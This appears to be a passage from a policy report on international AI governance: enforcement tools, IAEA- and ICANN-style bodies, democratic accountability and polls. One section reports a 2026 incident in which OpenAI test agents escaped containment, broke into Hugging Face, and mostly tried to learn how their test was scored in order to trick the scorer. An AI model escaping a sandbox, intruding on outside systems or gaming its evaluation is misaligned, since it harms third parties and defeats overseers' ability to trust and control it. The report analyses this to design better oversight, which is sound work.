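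Russia was harder to pressure. In March 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Within weeks, more than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats on the basis of British evidence. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent in April, but its task did not include naming a culprit, and Russia denied involvement. In November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council, which was embarrassing but did not force it to change anything.

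### Failures to detect and failures to act

The cases went wrong at different stages, as the table shows.

| Case | Did inspectors discover it? | Did governments act on the finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear programme | No, not until after the Gulf War | Yes: inspectors with wide powers dismantled it |
| North Korea's plutonium | Yes, from samples in 1992 | Partly: a freeze from 1994 to 2002, then broad sanctions in 2006 |
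| Iran's enrichment plant | No: an opposition group revealed it in 2002 | Yes, but sanctions took over four years |
| Syria's reactor | No: Israel destroyed it before they visited | No |
| Syria's chemical attacks | Yes, investigators identified those responsible | Little: Syria lost its vote |

Wider access and better intelligence can help inspectors detect violations, but they do not fix a failure to act on the violations found. That calls for different voting rules or automatic penalties. A larger inspectorate, for example, would not have led the Security Council to act on Syria in 2011.

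Delay would matter more for AI. The first UN sanctions on Iran came 15 months after the IAEA Board found it in noncompliance, long enough for a developer to complete four consecutive 100-day training runs. A penalty this late may still deter the next country, but it will not stop a developer from training the model that prompted the complaint.

### Penalties outside the Security Council

Governments have other ways to punish a violator, and some have worked well in aviation and finance. The table compares how they might work in an AI agreement.

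| Penalty | Who imposes it? | How fast? | Who can block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions | Security Council | Days if members agree, otherwise years | Any permanent member |
| Loss of the agency's benefits | The agency's board | Minutes for remote computing, once the board has voted | Enough board members to defeat the vote |
| Loss of market access | National regulators | Days or weeks | Nobody abroad, though courts at home may |
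| Financial blacklist | Financial Action Task Force | Months, since it meets three times a year | A few members, because it decides by consensus |
| No new chips | Governments of countries that make chips or the machines for them | Days to stop deliveries, months to have much effect | Any essential supplier can refuse to join |
| No cloud computing or models | Providers, or their governments | Minutes to days | The provider's government |
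| End of a rival's restraint | The rival | As soon as it learns of the breach | Nobody |

The IAEA's Board penalized Iran in March 2007 by suspending 22 of the agency's 55 aid projects there, but Iran continued to enrich uranium. A country that hopes to lead the world in AI is just as unlikely to stop developing it for the sake of aid.

In May 2021 American aviation regulators lowered Mexico's safety rating after finding that its supervision of airlines fell below international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing routes to the United States but could not add new ones. The regulators restored the rating in September 2023, after Mexico changed its laws and hired more inspectors. The United States did not need an international vote to impose or lift the restriction. An AI regulator could similarly refuse new models from a country with poor supervision while letting hospitals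 and businesses keep the ones they already use.

The Financial Action Task Force can put countries on a list for closer monitoring, which makes banks more cautious about dealing with them. Pakistan spent four years on this list and passed a series of laws against money laundering and terrorist finance before it came off in October 2022. The task force suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but has not blacklisted it, because members disagree. Market pressure therefore works best on a middle-sized country that needs foreign customers more than those customers need it.

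Withholding chips would hurt almost any country except the United States, which designs most of them. But the chips a country already owns keep working, and better training methods let it do more with them each year. Cloud computing is easier to cut off because the provider keeps the machines. Governments can act quickly, as the Trump administration did in June 2026 when it shut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The speed is useful, but a country whose access depends on one government's goodwill may decide to build its own models.

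The United States and China can put pressure on each other without the Security Council. The United States can restrict exports of chips, and China can restrict exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need. In 2025 each side used these controls and then relaxed some of them in a truce. Either could also respond to cheating by resuming its own training. This may be the strongest deterrent available, but if one side responds to a false alarm, the agreement collapses even though neither side cheated.

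A treaty could reduce this danger with a fixed sequence. An accused country would have, say, three days to admit inspectors and ten days to stop the disputed training. If the board then found a violation, agreed trade penalties would begin after 30 days unless two thirds of the members, excluding the accused, voted to cancel them. The other leading power could exceed the limit only after that. The penalty rule borrows the reversed veto from the 2015 agreement with Iran, and the sequence gives both sides time to discover a mistake. The 30-day wait should be shorter if a model is nearly finished.

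### The break-in at Hugging Face as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face. The incident shows how a response works when the violator is a company and events unfold over days.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff to agents moving through the company's network, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained it, and on 16 July told users in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not yet know who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

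The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 20 July, 12 days after the attack began, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved and blocked the test. It announced their involvement on 21 July. OpenAI took until 25 July to stop all training and use of the main model, and on 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family. A company with full control of its computers therefore took five to nine days to stop everything. Any shorter treaty deadline would require developers to build a faster way of shutting models down.

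OpenAI also invited three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at the company, accepted no payment and received more than a thousand unedited records of what agents had done and reasoned. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that most of the agents were trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer, contrary to the common belief that they were mainly trying to steal answers.

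The terms let OpenAI remove unpublished information from the investigators' report and excluded the company's own investigation and planned repairs from their scope. The investigators also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Their report was therefore good evidence about the agents but very little about the company's management. METR wants future investigations to examine causes as well, and acknowledges that a full one could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported. A shorter first inquiry could establish the basic facts while that work continued.

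California's law on reporting AI incidents did not lead to a report of the break-in. The law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from that office testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the law's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider it unclear whether the incident met all these conditions.

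Even if the law had applied, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August and then sent little more than a date and a short summary. It told the public two weeks before that deadline. A reporting law matters most for a company that would prefer to stay silent, so OpenAI's openness in this case does not show that voluntary reporting is enough.

The states had other powers. On 3 August, 15 states wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve evidence and stop such tests until it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). OpenAI could ignore the letter, but not the subpoena that the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued three weeks later. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. He wants a judge to order changes in the company's practices and make it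 give up related profits, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

OpenAI acted fastest because it had the records and could turn the models off, but it also decided what outsiders could examine. California can compel answers and ask a court for binding orders, but it took four months to file its case. METR explained the agents' behaviour better than anyone else outside the company, but it could not demand more evidence or order anyone to stop.

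### How the two models would have handled it

An IAEA for AI that only limited training compute would have had no role, because the agents escaped during a test and nothing suggests that their training exceeded an agreed limit. To cover such an escape, the treaty would also need a containment rule, such as a duty to keep models off outside networks during tests. The table assumes that both bodies have such a rule.

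| Question | Treaty agency like the IAEA | Private body like ICANN |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | OpenAI tells the US government, which tells the agency | OpenAI or Hugging Face tells the body directly |
| Earliest likely report | 20 or 21 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face, without a culprit |
| Who investigates? | Inspectors, probably on a day's notice | Auditors, if OpenAI's contract admits them |
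| Who can order a stop? | The US government, if its law allows | Nobody: the body can only threaten to expel OpenAI |
| How soon? | Hours for a regulator with the power; a few days for the board to meet | About three weeks before expulsion |

The IAEA's Board held an emergency meeting three days after Israel attacked Iran in 2025. An AI board that moved as quickly could have met by 24 July and called on the United States to stop the tests, but OpenAI had already blocked the test by then. If the company had refused to stop and the US government had supported it, the board could have gone to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

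The private body would have been more useful at the beginning. OpenAI later learned that the name of one of its servers had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. If the body had kept a security contact at every developer, it could have passed that name to OpenAI as soon as Hugging Face found it, which might have saved several days. But the body's penalty would be weak. ICANN normally gives a registrar 21 days to correct a breach of contract before ending its accreditation, and OpenAI would not need accreditation to run a test on its own computers.

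Neither body could have interrupted the attack between 8 and 13 July, because nobody outside OpenAI knew where it came from. The alert of 27 June offered a better opportunity to intervene. If developers had to report any escape from a test environment within 72 hours, a regulator would have known about this one by 30 June, eight days before the attack. The regulator could then have suspended similar tests until OpenAI fixed the fault. Such a rule would also produce many reports of harmless faults, so the regulator would need enough engineers to identify the serious reports.

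Arnold and Llerena similarly want developers to report a loss of control even if it harms nobody. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had opposed an earlier California bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Its author, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered this incident. Auditors might well have noticed the weak monitoring, but nobody can know whether they would have noticed it in time.

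A national regulator should therefore have the power to stop a test, because it can reach the company within hours and enforce its order in court. The international body should receive a copy of every serious report, warn other countries and check whether the regulator acted. If the regulator did nothing, the body could treat this as a violation by the state, much as the IAEA holds governments responsible for the nuclear plants in their territory.

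### Whether a body without force is useless

North Korea is the best evidence for the view that inspectors are useless without force. It broke its agreement, ignored the Board and the Council, and built nuclear weapons despite some of the heaviest sanctions in history. Inspectors' findings do not reliably restrain powerful states either. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA's chief, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States invaded less than two weeks later, and its own searches afterwards confirmed his finding.

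Iran's experience before 2018 suggests the opposite. Many governments that would not have cut their trade with Iran on America's word alone accepted sanctions after the IAEA's finding and the Council's vote. The sanctions became costly enough that Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium. They also depended on American financial power, so the IAEA's finding only partly explains their success.

An inspectors' finding can change the result by persuading undecided governments to penalize a violation, even though the finding itself carries no penalty. Suppose ten trading partners could each impose a penalty worth 1 point on a country that gains 5 points by cheating. If only three believe a rival's accusation, the country loses 3 points and still gains 2 overall. If an inspectors' report persuades four more, the country loses 7 points and would have done better to comply.

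The effect would be smaller against the United States or China, because many countries depend on their technology and would hesitate to punish them. A finding that one of them had broken a rule would matter mainly to the other, which has to decide whether to keep holding back. A report that clears the accused can be just as valuable, since it gives a worried government a reason not to respond to a rumour by racing.

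Military strikes have not replaced inspection in Iran. Murphy reported that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but nobody outside Iran can confirm what happened to the uranium. The United States, which bombed the sites, was one of the four governments that pressed Iran at the Board's November 2026 meeting to let the inspectors return.

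## Judging whether voters keep control

A country that joins an international AI body gives up some freedom to set its own rules. How much control its voters lose depends on how much they had before. In 2026 the US government made several important decisions about frontier AI without a vote in Congress, and it kept the reasons for some of them secret.

### What American voters control now

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order does not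 authorise compulsory licences or give anyone a right to enforce it in court.

The order relies on the president's general powers and cites no specific law about AI. It tells agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. It leaves "trusted partners" undefined and sets no date by which the public should get a model. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* warns that the White House and a few large companies could therefore keep a model among themselves indefinitely.

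Ten days later, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government's letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and replied that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders could not check either side's account because the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

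Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the directive's most likely legal basis. Congress passed that law, and officials regularly use it to restrict chip sales by private letter. But they had never used it as broadly as in this directive, and the Act exempts their decisions from most of the court review that other agencies face.

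The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on how it releases future models. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the department reserved the right to reimpose controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

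OpenAI was more cautious with its next model. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval of a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to compulsory licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

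Officials finished the voluntary framework around 1 August but did not publish it. The biggest AI companies have read it, while open-source developers were mostly left out (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government still refused to hand over key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026).

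Four days later, Americans voted in congressional elections without having been able to read the rules. It is reasonable to keep the hacking tests secret, since developers could use a published test to train their models to pass it, but that does not explain why the public cannot know who qualifies as a trusted partner or how a company can appeal. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a president who lets one political party use a new model before an election and denies it to the other.

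American voters still have considerable formal power to change the system, but they have too little information to judge how well officials are running it. A new Congress could require the government to publish its reasons for a ban, let courts review it, or give itself the right to overturn it, as the Center for American Progress recommends. The Center and Anthropic both accept that the government may sometimes need to block a dangerous model.

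### What voters elsewhere control

Customers in other countries lost access to Fable and Mythos, and their governments had no say. The European Commission said it was examining the consequences for European users and called the episode another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty (News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026)). It also asked the United States not to discriminate against its partners (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026)).

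Foreign governments could also lose early warning of dangerous models. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the unpublished US framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the British government might not learn what a new American model can do until everyone else does.

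An international body could have required the United States to give affected governments notice of the June order and a confidential explanation. It would not necessarily have stopped the order, because few governments would let foreigners overrule their export controls. The notice and explanation would have helped Europeans modestly and taken very little control from American voters.

### The case against a global body

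Suppose an American voter thinks an international AI inspector is treating a company unfairly. The voter can help choose a president, who appoints a secretary of state, who instructs an ambassador. The ambassador has one of perhaps 21 votes on a board that supervises a director general, who manages the inspector. The voter will also care about taxes, health care and much else when choosing a president, and so has little influence over the inspector.

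Robert Dahl, a leading American theorist of democracy, made this objection in *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999). He noted that citizens already have trouble controlling their own country's foreign policy, because it is remote from their lives and specialists dominate it. He expected them to have even less control over an international organisation, where officials from many countries bargain with one another. He wanted democracies to stop calling such organisations democratic and to count the loss of popular control as a disadvantage, but he did not think they should refuse to join.

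Many of the other votes would also belong to governments that their citizens did not freely elect. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024. If every country had one vote, autocracies could outvote democracies on what AI systems may say about politics. China would need a prominent place in any agreement to limit frontier training, and its citizens cannot remove the government that would cast its vote.

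A bad rule would also be difficult to repeal. If a 21-member board needs a two-thirds majority, eight members can block a repeal that the other 13 want, just as they can block a new rule. A US or Chinese veto over changes to the compute limit would have the same effect. A national parliament can usually repeal its own law by a simple majority after an election, so international rules let one generation of politicians bind the next much more tightly than national laws do.

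A single authority is also a more attractive target for capture. A company that wants weaker rules in 50 countries has to persuade 50 governments, but with a global regulator it might need to persuade only one board. Governments would also lose the chance to learn from each other's mistakes, as Japan and France can if they regulate AI differently. A mistake in a global rule affects everyone and leaves no country with different rules for comparison.

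The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld raised a more fundamental objection in *Unilateralism and Constitutionalism* (2004). He argued that Americans and Europeans drew different lessons from the Second World War. Many Europeans had seen popular nationalism lead to catastrophe, so they wanted international law to restrain nations, including democracies. In the American tradition, a constitution is law that a people makes for itself through its own politics. By that standard, even a good rule lacks democratic authority if international experts wrote it.

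The Trump administration's public objections are mostly about growth and American leadership. On 23 June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, argued in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* that countries that try to build all their own AI will fall behind, and that they should specialise and trade with trusted partners instead. Two days later Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, said that "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He was referring to efforts at the UN and at the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a body that China proposed.

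On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that international oversight was a "globalist scheme" to control AI and said he would not stifle the technology's growth. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Trump had earlier dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a hoax and written that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president.

Helberg may be right that 40 countries should not each build a frontier model, but that is not an argument against inspection, because a country that relies on American models has more reason to want a say in how the United States controls them. Foreign customers had been without Fable for 11 days when Helberg published his essay.

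The stronger, democratic version of Trump's objection is that Americans can vote out a president but not an international board. This is a real advantage of national control, but it is worth less when voters cannot find out what the president's officials have decided. Voters also cannot check whether a president's "high IQ" is an adequate safeguard. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the administration as nearly alone in opposing ground rules set by governments. Its isolation does not prove it wrong, because many of the governments that disagree would gain influence from an international body.

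Dahl's and Rubenfeld's arguments are strongest against a body that can write new rules on broad subjects. They are weaker against a fixed limit on training that Congress has debated and approved, because Americans would have made that commitment through their own politics. Inspectors are many steps removed from voters, but this matters less if they can only count chips and report the number. Designers can therefore reduce the loss of voter control by giving the body few decisions to make.

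### The case for a global body

Voters already live with the results of AI decisions made in other countries. One common principle is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. If an American company's AI agents could shut down a Spanish hospital, Spaniards have a claim to help decide how the company must contain those agents.

Taken literally, the principle goes too far. The philosopher Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that it would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything, because nearly any decision could affect people anywhere. Some theorists would give a vote only to people who must obey the resulting law, but this would leave the Spanish patients with no say. A sensible compromise is to give people more influence over a decision the more they stand to lose from it. Spaniards would then have a strong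 claim to a say in rules on containment, but hardly any in whether American schools use AI.

Shared rules can also give voters a choice they do not have alone. Suppose most American and Chinese voters want their own country to slow AI development, but only if the other country does too. Neither government can give them that without an agreement. Dahl recognised this problem in *A Democratic Dilemma* (1994), where he argued that people have more influence in a small political unit, but that a larger one may be able to solve problems the small one cannot.

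In *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik argue that international bodies can improve democracy within their member countries by restraining special interests, protecting minorities and giving citizens better information. They define democracy as requiring protection for individual rights and informed public debate as well as majority rule.

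Special interests often win because a few companies have much more at stake than any single voter. Suppose an AI safety rule would cost three developers $1 billion each and save 300 million people $20 each by preventing fraud. The public would gain $6 billion and the developers would lose $3 billion. But each developer would readily spend $50 million on lobbying to stop the rule, whereas few people would spend an afternoon defending it to save $20. The developers can also say that the rule would help foreign competitors. If those competitors had to follow the same rule, a legislature would find it easier to resist the lobbying.

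The June order covered one minority that might need protection, foreign nationals living legally in the United States, who pay taxes there but cannot vote. An international rule could require governments to explain why they had excluded people by nationality when a narrower measure might have worked. International inspectors can also help voters by publishing facts that the voters' own government would prefer to ignore, as the IAEA did in 2003 when it reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq.

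Erik Gartzke and Megumi Naoi replied to Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik in *Multilateralism and Democracy* (2011) that special interests can influence international organisations too. ICANN's record supports this, because the domain name industry can block policies that would apply to it. An AI forum designed mainly by developers would probably have the same fault. An international body can therefore do what Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik say it can for democracy only if the companies it regulates do not control it.

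In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Keohane proposed judging such bodies by whether democratic states continue to consent to them, whether they avoid serious injustice, whether they achieve more than any realistic alternative would, and whether they follow their own rules. A body must also release enough information for outsiders to check all this and challenge its aims. Buchanan and Keohane did not require worldwide elections, which they considered unrealistic, and they thought the consent of governments was not enough because many governments are undemocratic.

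An AI inspectorate with a narrow task could meet this standard even though nobody elects its inspectors, but it would have to publish its findings and let democratic members leave. Voters' demands should depend on their realistic alternatives. For Estonians, the alternative to an imperfect international body is a decision by the US government or an American company, neither of which they control. Americans could instead improve their own regulator, so they can reasonably demand more from an international body before accepting it.

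The standard has a gap, however, because a democratic government can keep consenting to a body that its parliament has never discussed. Legislatures therefore need their own power to approve and review membership, which the treaty and national law should give them.

### Whether Rodrik's trilemma applies

The economist Dani Rodrik argued in *The Globalization Paradox* (2011) that no country can fully combine deep economic integration, national sovereignty and democratic politics. Differences between national rules make trade more expensive, so deep integration requires countries to remove those differences. If each country adopts whatever rules attract trade and investment to do this, its voters lose control of those rules. If voters write the rules together in a global government, countries lose their sovereignty. Rodrik prefers the remaining option, which is to accept less integration and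 let each democracy keep its own rules.

AI companies face a similar conflict when they want to sell the same model everywhere. Suppose France requires a visible label on AI images and Japan does not. A company can make two versions, which costs money, or the countries can agree on one rule, which means at least one of them gives up its preference. The trilemma applies in full to an agreement that removes all such differences, because it would give companies a larger market and leave voters with less to decide.

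A limit on dangerous training runs is different because it is not meant to create a single market. France and Japan could both accept the limit and still have different laws on image labels, copyright and AI in schools. They would face a simpler trade-off, since a country cannot stay free to exceed the limit and also expect others to respect it. Voters can make this choice themselves, as they do when their country joins an arms control treaty.

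Rodrik's later paper, *Putting Global Governance in Its Place* (2020), supports the distinction. He accepted global rules for problems that all countries share, such as climate change, and for policies that benefit one country at the expense of others. He thought that most economic policies belong to neither group and that countries should decide them alone. Taxes on AI companies mostly do not belong to the second group, but racing to build a dangerous AI system plausibly does, because the winner's country gets most of the profits while everyone bears the risk.

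Penalties such as the trade bans that Trager and colleagues propose, or the loss of access to models under Altman's forum, can bring the trilemma back. A small country's parliament could still reject the rules, but the country would then lose a large part of its economy. This pressure is easier to justify for a limit on dangerous training than for a rule on copyright, so a treaty should allow trade penalties only for breaches that endanger other countries.

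### The same questions for four kinds of body

People who object to an unelected international board often compare it with an ideal national regulator, while supporters often compare it with companies at their worst. The table applies the same five questions to each.

| Question | IAEA-style body | ICANN-style body | National regulator | Company self-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders? | Member governments | Groups of companies, users and experts, and a nominating committee | Elected politicians, often with the legislature's approval | Shareholders or founders |
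| Who can overrule it? | Its board can overrule the staff; members can outvote one another | The groups can remove directors; a review panel can rule against the board | The legislature and the courts | The company's directors, or a government with a suitable law |
| Who can leave? | States, after giving notice | Companies, if they give up the contract that their business needs | Companies can leave the market; residents would have to emigrate | Customers, but not other people whom the model harms |
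| What does it publish? | General conclusions and accounts; it keeps most inspection details confidential | Most policy drafts, comments and board decisions | Usually its rules and reasons, with exceptions for national security | Whatever it chooses, plus what the law requires |
| Who can sue? | Hardly anyone, because international organisations usually have immunity | People and companies that a decision directly harms | People and companies with a legal interest, unless a law prevents it | Customers, injured people and public authorities, if a law gives them a claim |

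A national regulator has the best answers for its own citizens in most rows of the table. For example, Rost rated the US Food and Drug Administration's accountability for medical devices that use AI as "strong", because the agency publishes summaries of its decisions, holds public meetings of its advisers and can recall products. It had authorised more than 1,250 such devices by early 2025. Rost made the ratings alone and wants other researchers to repeat them.

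The American measures of June 2026 gave voters less control than a typical national regulator does. Elected politicians had appointed the officials responsible, a closer link to voters than an IAEA-style body could offer. But the government published no reasons for the order against Anthropic, and the order's probable legal basis left the company little chance of court review. An international inspectorate that published its conclusions every year would be more transparent, although Americans could not vote its leaders out.

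The national regulator's advantages also don't extend to people in other countries. A German harmed by an American model cannot elect the Americans who regulate it and may struggle to sue in an American court. The IAEA-style body at least gives the German government a vote, and the ICANN-style body lets individual Germans take part directly, though few have the time.

The answers can't be combined into a single score, because a body with excellent publications but no way to correct a mistake has a serious fault that more publications would not repair. Across the six arrangements that Rost compared, the ability of affected people to challenge decisions was under strain more consistently than the ability of outsiders to correct or stop an AI system. An inspector who can close a data centre is therefore not enough, because the company that owns it and the public that depends on it also need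 someone independent to hear their objections.

Before voting on a proposed body, legislators could add a column for it to the table. They should be particularly wary if the answer to "who can overrule it?" is the same group that appoints its leaders, because that arrangement would suit a government that wanted to use the body to avoid its own parliament.

### What the public says

Surveys suggest that many people would welcome an international AI agency. In 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked about 3,600 registered American voters whether the United States should work to create an international agency that would set standards for large AI projects and inspect them for compliance. Just over three quarters were in favour, including large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats. Respondents received a short briefing and arguments for and against before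 answering, so they were better informed than those in most polls.

Support for regulating AI extends well beyond the United States. Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) and found that 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation. When asked who should regulate it, 76 per cent wanted international laws, and somewhat fewer wanted regulation by their own government. People could support both, so the result does not show that they would choose an international regulator over a national one.

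Many people would also accept slower progress. In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), a survey of about 3,100 American adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred faster development. These views differ sharply from Trump's position, although the question omitted how much slower progress would be and what would happen if China did not slow down.

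Trust depends heavily on who would be in charge. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 per cent trusted their own country and 53 per cent trusted the European Union, but only 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. A forum led by the United States would therefore start with a disadvantage abroad, and one led by China with a larger one. Pew did the survey before the United States cut foreigners off from Fable, so trust in the United States may have changed since.

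Polls like these measure what people think, but experiments can explain what would make them accept a particular body. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg gave people in four countries descriptions of international organisations with randomly varied details. One person might read about an open organisation with poor results and another about a closed one that solved problems well. Because the details were random, differences in the answers had to come from the descriptions.

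People cared about both how an organisation made decisions and what it achieved, and they responded to democratic procedures, expertise and fairness. The researchers therefore rejected the idea that one quality, such as good results, is enough to make a body legitimate in the public's eyes. More of these qualities mattered for economic organisations than for security organisations, and fewest mattered for climate organisations. An AI body could fall into any of these groups, so its founders should not assume that people will accept a closed process because the danger is serious.

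Other experiments suggest that politicians can change these opinions. In *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2021), Dellmuth and Tallberg showed people in Germany, Britain and the United States messages that praised or criticised international organisations. Criticism had more effect than praise, and messages from governments and civil society groups had more effect than those from the organisations themselves. An AI agency could therefore lose support quickly if a president attacked it, and its own publicity would probably do little to win that support back.

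Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli surveyed more than 40,000 people in 17 countries for *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024). They found more support for a world government when they described it as democratic or said that it would deal only with global problems. An AI inspectorate would be far less powerful than a world government, but the result fits the case for giving the inspectorate a narrow task.

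### What polls cannot show

The biggest source of error in a poll is the wording of its questions, which a larger sample does not fix. With 3,600 randomly chosen voters, chance alone would usually move the result by less than two percentage points in either direction, but the wording could move it much further. "Should an international agency inspect large AI projects?" sounds harmless, but support might be considerably lower if the question added that the agency's board would include China and could call for an American company to stop training its best model.

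People also answer survey questions about institutions they have never thought about. Few voters could say how the IAEA chooses its board, so their support for a similar AI agency is mostly a judgement about the idea of inspection. Their opinions might change during a real campaign, when they would hear opponents talk about foreign inspectors and supporters talk about rogue AI agents. The surveys above also predate the break-in at Hugging Face, so they can't show whether it made people more willing to accept foreign oversight or more eager for national control.

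A government could learn more by testing public support for specific designs. It could ask half of a random sample about an agency whose findings parliament can review, and the other half about the same agency without that review. It could then add a drawback, such as a year's delay in new AI products, and see how many people still agreed. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study a subject for several days before voting on it, would show whether people still support the agency after a long debate.

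Voters' control of the body depends on whether they could correct it after changing their minds, and the evidence for that is in the rules on appointment, publication, appeal and withdrawal. Polls measure whether people accept an arrangement today. Even overwhelming support would not establish control, because people can approve of an agency that publishes little and that they cannot change, just as they can approve of a king.

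## Writing national control into the treaty and the law

A legislature can protect its voters' control over an AI agreement at several points, from its first instructions to negotiators to the rules for leaving. But other members can demand the same protections, and the agreement won't reassure anyone if every member can easily escape its obligations.

### Before a country joins

By the time a treaty reaches a parliament, the text is usually final and members can only accept or reject it. A negotiating mandate gives them influence earlier. Danish ministers present their position on important European Union proposals to a parliamentary committee before they negotiate, and cannot go ahead if a majority opposes it. Under a US trade law that expired in 2021, the president had to give Congress 90 days' notice before starting talks and publish the text 60 days before signing. In return, Congress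 promised to vote on the result without amending it.

A mandate for AI talks could let negotiators agree to chip counts by foreign inspectors but not to any rules on what models may output. Publishing the whole mandate would reveal to the other side how far the negotiators can go, so a legislature could publish its aims and show the fallback positions only to a committee.

The treaty then needs approval, which under the US Constitution takes two thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can block it. In 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, three years after President Clinton had signed it. Congress can approve some international agreements by ordinary majorities in both houses instead, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993, when the Senate's vote of 61 to 38 would have been too few for a treaty. Britain's Parliament has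 less power, because the government only has to show it a treaty for 21 sitting days before ratifying. The House of Commons can delay ratification by voting against the treaty, but the government doesn't have to hold a vote.

Presidents can also avoid a vote by making a political commitment, as Barack Obama did with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, so Donald Trump was able to leave it in 2018 without asking Congress. An AI agreement made this way would be quick to reach, but China would know that it might last only until the next American election.

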